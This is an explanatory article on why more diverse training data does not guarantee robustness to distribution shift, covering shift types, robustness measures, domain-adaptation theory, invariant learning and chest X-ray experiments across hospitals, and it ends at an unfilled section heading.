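# Why more diverse training data does not guarantee robustness to distribution shift, and what monitoring and detection add

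## What distribution shift, data diversity and monitoring mean

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A classifier that finds tumours in tissue slides from one hospital may do much worse on slides from another that stains and photographs tissue differently. Developers usually respond by collecting more varied training data. This often helps, but it sometimes does nothing and occasionally makes the model worse, and no dataset can include every future condition. Operators therefore also monitor models after release to catch shifts that the training data did not cover.

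The *training distribution* is the population that the training examples come from, defined by which inputs occur, how often, and with which correct answers (labels). The *deployment distribution* is the corresponding population when the model is in use. Developers normally test a model on held-back examples from the training distribution, so it can pass its tests and still fail after deployment. Inputs from outside the training distribution are *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

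*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a case its authors encountered. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had trouble getting blood from healthy men, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. Among real patients, the healthy and the sick would not have differed in those ways.

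### Covariate, label and concept shift

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given input does not, so P(y | x), the probability of label y given input x, stays the same. A cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs faces covariate shift when it receives cartoons, because the images look different but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

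In *label shift*, the frequencies of the classes, P(y), change while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses flu as its example. During an outbreak, more people have flu, but it causes the same cough as before.

*Concept shift* changes the correct label, or its probability, for the same input. Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks, so the correct label for the same picture of a soft drink depends on where the user lives.

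These categories overlap a little. In the outbreak, a coughing patient is more likely than before to have flu, so P(y | x) has changed too. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that this can happen with this kind of shift in general. The simplest convention is to use "label shift" when changed class frequencies explain the whole shift, and "concept shift" when the link between input and label changes. Real shifts are usually mixed. A new hospital may bring a different scanner, sicker patients and different diagnostic criteria at once.

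### In-support and out-of-support shift

Another distinction applies to all three and depends on the *support* of a distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that could reasonably occur under it. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) explains the idea with a classifier that tells cats from dogs.

If 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model can score well by relying partly on backgrounds such as sofas and lawns. Reversing the proportions, so that most cats are outdoors and most dogs indoors, creates an *in-support shift*. Every new photograph could also have appeared in training, only with a different frequency. The model's accuracy still falls, because the background now usually suggests the wrong animal.

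Suppose instead that every training photograph was taken during the day and the model is then given photographs taken at night. This is an *out-of-support shift*, because the training data contain nothing like the new inputs and the model has to extrapolate. Both examples are covariate shifts, since a dog should still be labelled a dog on a sofa or in the dark. But correcting for the reversal requires a better balance among the kinds of photograph the developer already has, while handling the night photographs requires information that the training set lacks.

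The boundary between in-support and out-of-support examples is unclear in natural data. To study a shift from photographs to sketches, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell the two collections apart and used it to estimate how plausibly each sketch could have come from the photographs. By this estimate, some sketches counted as in-support.

### What "more diverse data" can mean

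Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators described them as diverse. The creators of only 52.9% of the datasets explicitly justified why they needed diverse data, and the reviewers found that curators tend to treat size as if it were diversity.

A developer who promises more diverse data may mean more sources, such as additional hospitals, scanners or websites, or more conditions within one source, such as a wider range of ages and both fixed and portable machines at the same hospital. The developer may also mean more examples of what is already there. *Data diversity* properly refers to the range of sources and conditions, which is separate from the number of examples. *Places* (2016) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment: 100,000 pictures of the same bedroom would be a large dataset with very little diversity.

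Variety and dataset size usually increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Adding images from a second hospital increases both, so either could explain a rise in accuracy. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained digit classifiers on sets of 60,000 images of a single style and on sets of 120,000 that mixed two styles. Training on both plain and swollen digits gave a slightly higher AUC than training on plain digits alone (0.994 against 0.992, where 1 is perfect). The mixed set also had twice as many images, so the comparison doesn't show that variety caused the improvement.

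Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effects of dataset size and diversity separately. They labelled images by two attributes, such as shape and colour, trained on some combinations and tested on the rest. With three values per attribute and only three of the nine combinations in training, accuracy on the unseen combinations still dropped by 60–80% after they increased the number of images fourfold. Adding attribute values without enlarging the dataset helped, and so did adding combinations. But accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most of their datasets only when training covered at least three quarters of all combinations.

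Language models show a similar pattern. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) reports that models trained on 10,000 varied examples often did better on out-of-distribution reasoning problems than models trained on 100,000 less varied ones, whereas dataset size mattered more on ordinary test problems. Someone who tests only on ordinary problems can therefore conclude that size matters most.

There is also no agreed way to measure diversity. Sourget and colleagues applied the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a dataset, to nine sets of digit images. The set of thin digits ranked as the most diverse when they computed the score from raw pixels, but second from last when they used features from a pretrained image network.

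### Spurious correlation and worst-group accuracy

The sofas and lawns are an example of a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. Spurious correlations also occur in text. In one standard collection of sentence pairs, words like "never" appear disproportionately in pairs that contradict each other, so a model can guess "contradiction" from the word alone.

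*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds. It combined photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, mostly matching waterbirds to water and landbirds to land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A model with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test data, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

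That second figure is the model's *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy on the predefined group of cases it handles worst. Average accuracy hides this weakness because rare groups contribute little to it. But because someone must define the groups beforehand, worst-group accuracy will not reveal reliance on a spurious feature that nobody thought of.

Waterbirds is an in-support problem, and improving performance on it does not necessarily require more data. Training on the same images with early stopping and a method that minimises the worst group's error raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, while average accuracy fell to 93.2%. Adding new sources can even introduce a spurious correlation. A radiology resident interviewed by Sourget and colleagues named the scanner as the main source of diversity in chest X-rays. Training on images from one scanner alone reduced accuracy considerably, but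 adding images from the other scanner led the model to learn a shortcut, meaning that it relied on a spurious feature.

### Effective robustness

Comparing models only by their accuracy on shifted data can be misleading. Suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary test data and 75% on shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy fell by 14 points and A's by only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to introduce *effective robustness*, which separates resistance to a shift from general accuracy.

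Their measure starts with a group of baseline models that share the same training data and have no special treatment for robustness. Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested each one twice, on ImageNet's ordinary test set and on ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had gathered by repeating the original procedure. Then they plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, after a logit transformation, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line gives a prediction, β, of the shifted accuracy that a model with a given ordinary accuracy should have. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above that line:

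ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is ordinary accuracy and acc₂ is shifted accuracy. If the line predicted 70% for model A and 79% for model B, A would have an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −3. A score of zero does not mean that a model is unharmed, only that it suffers the usual drop.

The same paper tested whether more data raises a model above the line. Models trained on larger random subsets of ImageNet, ranging from one thirty-second to half of the images, had higher accuracy but no greater effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Varying the number of classes did not change effective robustness either. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) later reported the same pattern on several other datasets, where more data of the same kind moved models along the line.

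These were subsets of one collection, so they provide evidence about size much more than about variety. Across all 204 models in the 2020 study, only training on larger and more diverse datasets improved robustness to several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small and uneven. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below it.

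Effective robustness can rise while accuracy falls, so Taori and colleagues paired it with *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes. Effective robustness also assumes a linear trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy, which some shifts lack. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. Even where the trend holds overall, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of the shifted test data, sometimes more than half of it, in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*).

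Judging whether diverse data helps requires comparing models with different training sets, and this is where robustness is hardest to measure. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test set, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the test set was drawn from YFCC. Controlling for accuracy on both test sets at once shrank the apparent advantage of models trained on captioned web images, so a claim that varied data brought robustness depends partly on which test set is treated as ordinary.

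### Noticing, judging and responding

Once a model is in use, its operator has to notice when the data change, judge whether the change does harm, and respond.

A *shift detector* compares a batch or stream of incoming data with reference data, while an *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* scores a single input by how unlike the training data it is. Neither necessarily shows whether the model's answers are still correct. A model may make no errors on cartoons even though they look nothing like its training photographs, and concept shift can severely reduce accuracy while the inputs look unchanged.

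A *harmful shift* is one that raises the model's error by more than a stated tolerance, so judging whether a shift is harmful means estimating that error. Comparing predictions with correct labels would do this, but in many settings the labels arrive late or never. For example, a biopsy may settle a diagnosis weeks after the model's prediction.

The right response depends on the kind of shift. For covariate shift, developers can retrain with more weight on the training examples that resemble the new inputs. Dive into Deep Learning notes that this reweighting fails for inputs that had no chance of appearing in training. For label shift, developers can estimate the new class frequencies and correct for them. Severe concept shift usually requires collecting new labels and retraining. In the meantime, an operator can pass doubtful cases to a person or switch the model off.

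Three quantities describe how well a monitor works. The *false alarm rate* is the share of checks made when nothing is wrong that still raise an alarm. At a rate of 1%, one check a day produces three or four false alarms a year, and a hospital that checks fifty models daily would get one about every two days. *Recall* is the share of real problems that the monitor flags. It means little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of inputs, between the start of a change and the alarm. A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, and it lengthens the delay for slow changes such as wear on a traffic camera's lens.

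## What theory says about the limits of training data

Learning theory shows that a model's accuracy carries over to new data if the deployment inputs resemble the training inputs closely enough and a single model can do well on both. Without some assumption like this, no amount or variety of training data guarantees anything about inputs unlike the training inputs. Other proofs show that varied data can make a model robust to changes that were absent from its training data, but they also rest on assumptions, which often don't hold for deployed systems.

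### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. They considered a classifier with two possible outputs, such as a spam filter that learns from one group of users' email (the *source*) and then serves a new user (the *target*). Leaving out a term for sampling error, any model h satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

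where ε_S(h) is the model's error on the source and ε_T(h) is its error on the target.

The *divergence*, d, measures how different the source and target inputs are for the kind of model in use. Any two models of that kind disagree on some percentage of source inputs and some percentage of target inputs. Half the divergence, ½d, is the largest gap between those two percentages for any pair of models. If two spam filters disagree on 2% of the old users' email and 30% of the new user's, ½d is at least 28 percentage points.

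The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of that kind could reach. If the best such model gets 3% of the old email and 4% of the new email wrong, λ is 7%. It is large when no single model can classify both well, for instance because the new user treats newsletters as spam and everyone else wants them.

The proof compares h with the best compromise model, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

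More examples from the same source reduce sampling error and help in finding a model with a low ε_S, but they do not change d or λ. More varied sources can reduce the divergence d. In a bound for several sources, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues compare the target with a weighted mixture of the sources, and a mixture may come close to a target that no single source resembles. But λ is then the lowest combined error that one model can reach on the mixture and the target, so it can rise when a new source brings conflicting labels.

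A developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measuring its accuracy. Estimating λ requires labelled target data, and a developer with enough of that would have little need for the source model. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible because people use much the same words to praise or criticise any product. With clothing reviews as the target, more distant sources led to higher error, as the theory predicts. For book and DVD reviews, however, the distance term alone was well above 50%, so the bound did not guarantee better accuracy than random guessing. The bound is only an upper limit on error, so a model can do well even when the divergence is large.

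Under the same theory, it can be better to ignore other sources altogether. For a model with 1,600 features and a source-target gap typical of the reviews, the bound is lowest with no source data once the developer has about 3,130 labelled target examples, even if the supply of source data is infinite. Source data add a fixed bias, whereas the error from having few target examples keeps shrinking as more are collected.

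### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on X-rays from its old scanners and then buys a new scanner. Some of the new images contain a bright ring that no old image has. In world A, the ring is a harmless artefact, and every patient whose image shows one is healthy. In world B, the ring is a sign of a disease that the old scanners were not sensitive enough to show, and every patient whose image shows one is ill.

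The old images and their labels are identical in both worlds, so training produces the same classifier. If it classifies 30% of the ring images as "ill", its error rate on them is 30% in world A and 70% in world B. Whatever the percentage, the two error rates sum to 100%, so in at least one world the classifier gets at least half of the ring images wrong.

More images without rings would not help, however many hospitals they came from. Unlabelled images with rings would not help either, because they would look the same in both worlds. The developer needs labels for ring images or outside knowledge of what the ring means. A larger collection might include labelled rings, but the same argument would apply to whatever it still lacked, so no training set can rule out every shift of this kind.

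Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved general results of this type in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, for a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. A small divergence and a small λ are enough for the learner to succeed, as the bound implies. Assuming covariate shift and only one of these conditions is not enough. For any learning algorithm and any amount of data, there is then a situation in which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of misclassifying at least half of the target data.

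One of their constructions shows how little covariate shift guarantees. It puts the source inputs at the odd multiples of a tiny number along a line, all with negative labels, and the target inputs at the even multiples, all with positive labels. The two sets interleave so finely that models with a single cut-off can barely separate them, so the divergence is close to zero. No input occurs in both sets, so no input changes its label and the shift counts as a covariate shift. Yet the best model for the source gets nearly every target input wrong. Photographs and sentences also rarely recur exactly, so covariate shift alone puts little constraint on their labels in new data.

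Retraining with more weight on the examples that resemble the new inputs is not guaranteed to help either. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is positive except between 0.7 and 0.9. The model can only apply a cut-off, labelling everything below it positive and everything above it negative. Ordinary training sets the cut-off at 0.7, which mislabels 10% of the training data. If all the deployment inputs lie above 0.9, this model labels them all negative. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 1, so the model labels them all positive. This cuts the error from 100% to zero if the correct deployment labels are positive, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are negative, and the learner receives the same data in both cases.

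These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that failure is common. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a model to a new domain clearly works in practice. A model that has learned the shape of dogs from daytime photographs may well recognise a dog at night, but those photographs cannot establish that shape will remain a reliable guide.

Unlabelled deployment data can provably help in some settings. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are usually much easier to get than labelled ones.

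### When the label changes and the input does not

A hypothetical filter predicts whether a website's moderators will remove a post. Under the current rules, they remove 90% of posts of a certain kind, so the filter's best fixed prediction for these posts is "remove", which is wrong 10% of the time. If the website then relaxes its rules and moderators remove only 20% of these posts, a filter that still predicts "remove" will be wrong 80% of the time, even though people are writing the same posts as before.

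For these posts, the divergence in the bound is zero because the inputs have not changed, so the shift affects only λ. Always predicting "remove" gives a total error of 10% + 80% = 90% across the two periods, and always predicting "keep" gives 90% + 20% = 110%, so λ is the lower of the two, 90%. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 100%, and the actual error is 80%.

More posts from the old period would only confirm the old rule. A developer could include the website's rules in the model's inputs and train on sites with different rules. This would turn this concept shift into a change in the inputs, but it works only for causes of change that someone thought to record.

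No monitor without labels can detect the change. The posts, the filter's predictions and its confidence scores all have the same distribution before and after, so any alarm based only on them goes off equally often in both periods. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per check therefore has a 1% chance per check of detecting the change. In practice, new rules may also alter what people post, and a monitor could detect that side effect, but it still couldn't measure how many predictions were now wrong.

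A few labels are enough to detect a change this large. If an operator checks ten of these posts and raises an alarm when the filter is wrong on five or more, the check gives a false alarm about 0.2% of the time and catches the change more than 99% of the time. Smaller changes in error take more labels to detect.

### Learning what stays the same across environments

The theoretical case for diversity starts from several training distributions, called *environments*, such as different hospitals, countries or years. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cows stand in green pasture, and in another 90% do. A model trained on the pooled photographs can still use grass as a sign of a cow. But the link between grass and cows varies between the countries, while the animal's own features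 identify a cow in both.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) tries to keep only the features whose relationship with the label is the same everywhere. It splits the model into a part Φ that extracts features from the input and a part w that turns those features into a prediction. It then minimises the total error over the training environments,

Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ),

where Rₑ is the error in environment e, on the condition that the same w is the best possible choice for Φ's features in every environment separately.

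"Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) illustrates the condition with a small example. The task is to predict Y from X₁, which causes Y, and X₂, which Y causes. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For a model that uses both inputs, the best weight on X₂ is σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Because the best weights differ, this model fails the IRM condition. For a model that uses only X₁, the best weight is exactly 1 in both environments, so it meets the condition. The X₁ model is less accurate in training, but it keeps working if the link between Y and X₂ later breaks.

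The environments must differ in distribution. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which features are stable. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations.

### How many environments are enough

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many training environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs. In their model, each example has invariant features, whose link to the label never changes, and d_e spurious features, whose link to the label depends on the environment. When the input is a linear mixture of all these features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features if there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, its best solution relies on spurious features.

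Suppose there are two spurious features, colour and background. In environment 1, positive examples average 1 on colour and 3 on background. In environment 2, they average 3 and 1. Negative examples have the same averages with the sign reversed, and the random variation is the same everywhere. Each feature's average changes between environments, but for positive examples their sum averages 4 in both, so the sum looks just like an invariant feature. In environment 3, positive examples average 2 on colour and −2 on background. The sum averages 0 there, and no other combination of the two features has the same non-zero average in all three environments. In general, each new environment adds an equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and a combination of d_e spurious features can satisfy d_e equations.

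With too few environments, a solution that relies on spurious features has lower training error than the invariant one, so better optimisation makes the problem worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct predictors that use only spurious features and still beat the invariant predictor in training environments where the spurious signal is strong enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments are often enough in their experiments. In one experiment, the model classifies handwritten digits that are coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Colour is the only spurious feature, so two environments are the minimum that the linear theory requires. Natural images have many more spurious features. Slides from ten hospitals may differ in stain, scanner, focus, compression, patient age and much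 else, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect spurious features to far outnumber environments in data of this kind.

The result is worse for non-linear mixtures, the realistic case for images. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinary model in any environment sufficiently far from the training ones. If the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy can be close to zero. Training environments that roughly cover the whole range of possible environments would prevent this, but ordinary training should then work just as well. The result therefore supports using broad data rather than relying on a clever objective to make up for narrow data.

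The analysis assumes features with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, unlimited examples from each environment, and a known environment for every example. Hospitals can usually meet the last condition because they record where a scan came from, but text collected from the web often has no such record. No deployed system has unlimited examples, and concept shift violates the central assumption that the invariant features keep their link to the label.

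### How different the environments must be

Counting environments is not enough if they barely differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure their separation with a number γ, which is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the invariant ones. In their main setting, environments differ only in how strongly the label affects the spurious features. If they do not differ in this at all, no algorithm can identify the invariant features from any amount of data. If they do, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

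k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where d is the total number of feature dimensions and k is the number of invariant ones. Halving the separation therefore quadruples the data required, so a few very different hospitals can be worth more than many similar ones.

This formula also requires the environments to vary in every spurious direction, since a large difference in scanners does not expose a shortcut based on patient age. Zhou and colleagues give a general condition for this that requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. This matches the count from Rosenfeld and colleagues. Fewer can be enough when the spurious features vary in a simpler pattern.

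Even with enough data, the problem may be impractical to solve. Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search could solve with a reasonable number of examples but no efficient algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. On artificial data with 20 features, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. These cases are deliberately hard, and the paper also lists kinds of structure that make the search easy, such as invariant features that depend on only a few of the inputs.

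Their experiments with coloured digits suggest that the data matter more than the training method. Increasing diversity by raising γ from 0 to 0.8 improved worst-group accuracy from 54% to 76% with ordinary training and from 61% to 84% with IRM. Greater diversity therefore added 22 or 23 points, while switching to IRM added 7 or 8. On Waterbirds, accuracy with ordinary training rose from 68% to 84%, but "high diversity" there meant removing the bias that linked birds to backgrounds, so the result is stronger evidence for balancing data than for adding environments. The theory assumes linear relationships and Gaussian features, which neither dataset has.

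When developers know the spurious attribute, they can aim for a more specific kind of diversity. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove that even with unlimited data, the best model for the training distribution can be almost perfect on it and still fail when a spurious correlation changes. They also prove that a model's error stays the same under such a change if, among examples with the same label, its outputs do not depend on the spurious attribute. In the Waterbirds dataset, such a model would treat waterbirds the same way over land as over water.

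To measure that dependence from recorded attributes, their method needs training examples of every combination of label and attribute. Waterbirds barely meets this requirement, with 56 training examples of waterbirds on land. The guarantee also assumes that class frequencies stay fixed and that images of each combination look the same in use as in training. It would not cover a waterbird on a kind of background absent from training, or a new camera that changed every image.

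### Diversity thresholds in transformers

Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, can also learn either a general rule or a shortcut. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that the variety of the training sequences can determine which one they learn. In their task, a special trigger appears twice in a sequence of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. For example, after "KEY blue", some filler and a second "KEY", the answer is "blue".

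In every training sequence, the stretch of filler before the first trigger is as long as the stretch between the two triggers. The answer is therefore always at the midpoint, and the model can learn to copy from there without looking for the trigger. This positional shortcut scores 100% on the training data. The general solution, an *induction head*, finds the earlier trigger and copies the next token. The two solutions give different answers only when the two stretches differ in length, which never happens in training.

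If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with filler of length ℓ, the result depends on what the paper calls the max-sum ratio:

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

To use the shortcut, the model has to learn a separate position for each length, so varied lengths split the shortcut's training signal, while every sequence strengthens the induction head. R measures the strongest positional signal relative to the combined signal for the general rule. It is 1 with a single length and about 0.27 with lengths spread evenly from 3 to 8. The model learns the general rule when R is below a threshold roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens, and uses the shortcut when R is well above it. With more triggers, the training data needs more varied lengths, because the signal for the general rule is divided among the triggers.

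Widening the range of lengths does not always lower R efficiently. Lengths from 1 to 6 give an R of about 0.41, although they cover as many values as lengths from 3 to 8. If the range starts at 1, the number of lengths needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers. If it starts at a length comparable to the number of triggers, the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of triggers. This second kind of range is more useful, but its longer sequences take more computation.

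This is strong theoretical support for diversity, since varying one property of the data lets the model handle a kind of sequence absent from its training data. The proof covers a one-layer transformer after a single large update to each of its two sets of weights, and the input format gives the model the previous token at each position. When Kawata and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer in a more usual way, more variety still favoured the general rule, but the transition was less sharp. They also knew which shortcut was available and which property to vary. Developers of deployed language models seldom know either, and ordinary test data would not reveal the shortcut.

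Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, find a limit to what diverse training tasks can achieve. They study models that infer a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Each task is to predict a number from a weighted sum of input features, and each family of training tasks uses weights from a restricted set. The trained model can handle any combination of the weights it was trained on, including combinations that had no chance of appearing in training. Roughly, training on tasks that use the first feature and tasks that use the second prepares the model for tasks that mix the two, but not for tasks that depend on a third. The error grows as the new task's weights point further away from the training weights.

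The proof covers a simplified transformer and linear tasks, though Kwon and colleagues report experiments that extend the findings to standard transformers and non-linear tasks. In the linear setting, a developer can calculate whether a new task is a combination of the old ones. That calculation requires a list of the underlying features, which nobody has for tasks such as summarising a legal contract or reading an X-ray.

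## Experiments that add data sources or conditions

To measure the effect of diversity, researchers train one model on a narrow dataset and a second on the same data plus data from a new hospital, scanner or weather condition, then test both on the same cases. The second model usually does better on cases that resemble the added data. Results on other cases are mixed, and the second model can do worse on some groups of patients even when the test data come from the same hospitals as the training data.

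### A second hospital's X-rays

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used chest X-rays from four hospitals, in public datasets of 100,000 to 243,000 images each. For each of nine labels (seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding"), they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. There are 12 ways to choose the first and second hospital, so the nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

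Both networks were tested on held-out images from both hospitals and compared on worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups (patients with and without the label at each hospital). Adding the second hospital to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the comparisons (47 of 108), even though the test should have favoured the two-hospital network, since the other network was trained on images from only one of the hospitals.

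The two-hospital networks were also trained on more images. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined training sets to the size of the single-hospital ones, the share of harmful additions rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the first comparison came from having more images.

Their explanation is that combining images from different hospitals creates a spurious correlation. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images from one hospital and 1.3% of those from another, so the hospital where an image was taken helps predict the diagnosis. A network given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of each image identified the correct hospital out of four 73% of the time. The networks trained to detect disease also encoded the hospital in their internal features. A simple classifier using those features could separate the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from the training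 data, but it identified the disease only 70–80% of the time.

A network that uses the hospital as a shortcut should improve on sick patients at hospitals where the disease is common and on healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare, and get worse on everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. For most diseases, the harm was also greater when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one.

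### When the shortcut gives the right answer

Suppose that 20% of the patients X-rayed at hospital A have a certain disease, but only 2% at hospital B. A patient's image shows a pattern that is ten times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing this pattern multiplies the odds of disease by ten. At hospital A, the odds rise from 20 to 80 to 200 to 80, a probability of 71%. At hospital B, they rise from 2 to 98 to 20 to 98, a probability of 17%.

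Both probabilities are correct as long as the prevalences stay the same, and a doctor who knew which hospital the patient came from should arrive at the same figures. But if an outbreak raised the prevalence at hospital B to 20%, the correct probability there would become 71%, while the network would still give 17%. The network would also underestimate the risk at a third hospital whose images looked like B's but whose patients were ill as often as A's.

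Whether this behaviour appears harmful in a test depends on the decision threshold. If the network labels a patient as sick when the probability of sickness exceeds 50%, the evidence for sickness must be stronger than 4 to 1 at hospital A and 49 to 1 at hospital B. A network trained only at A would require only 4 to 1 for patients at both hospitals. Adding B's data therefore makes the network miss more of B's sick patients, who may become the group on which it performs worst. It also reduces false alarms among B's healthy patients, who make up 98% of patients there, so the network makes fewer mistakes overall. With a threshold of 10%, the network would flag the example image at both hospitals.

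The thresholds in the X-ray experiment seem to have suited the healthy majority. Median worst-group accuracy was 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, while random guessing would average 50% in every group. Compton and colleagues also chose when to stop training using a score that ignores the patient's hospital, and they acknowledge that using worst-group accuracy instead might have improved the two-hospital networks.

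AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold. In the example, knowing the hospital multiplies the odds of every patient at B by the same factor, so their order and the AUC at B stay the same. Compton and colleagues plot AUC values in an appendix, but the 43% refers only to worst-group accuracy. They also cite a 2018 finding by Zech and colleagues that training on two hospitals raised average accuracy and AUC on a test set drawn from both.

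These findings are compatible, because average performance can improve while a model misses more of one hospital's sick patients. The 43% is stronger evidence that adding data from a second hospital changes which patients the model gets wrong than that it makes the model worse at detecting disease.

The example also suggests why adding a hospital hurt accuracy more for some diseases than for others. When the evidence favours disease by 1,000 to 1, the probability of disease is 99.6% at hospital A and 95% at hospital B, so the hospital hardly matters. An enlarged heart is easier to recognise than pneumonia. Adding a hospital nearly always raised worst-group accuracy for enlarged hearts but seldom did so for pneumonia, although the prevalence of both conditions varied widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation, but add that hospitals may also label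 the diseases differently.

### Balancing the hospitals

The obvious remedy is to make the disease equally common in both parts of the training set, which Compton and colleagues did by discarding healthy images from the hospital with the lower prevalence. In the example, 10,000 images from hospital B would include 200 with the disease. To reach 20% prevalence, the developer would keep those 200 and only 800 of the 9,800 healthy ones, losing 90% of the hospital's data.

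Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had lowered worst-group accuracy, and in 33 of them it also beat training on one hospital. Across all 108 comparisons, balancing cut the share of additions that lowered worst-group accuracy from 43% to about 20%. But in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had not lowered accuracy, the network did worse with balancing than with the unbalanced mixture, probably because balancing discarded images.

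Balancing the data would also make the network overestimate the risk of disease at hospital B. The network would behave as though 20% of the hospital's patients were sick, so it would give a probability of 71% for the image whose true probability is 17%. This would protect sick patients if prevalence rose, but until then it would produce false alarms unless someone recalibrated the network for hospital B.

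### Choosing which hospital to add

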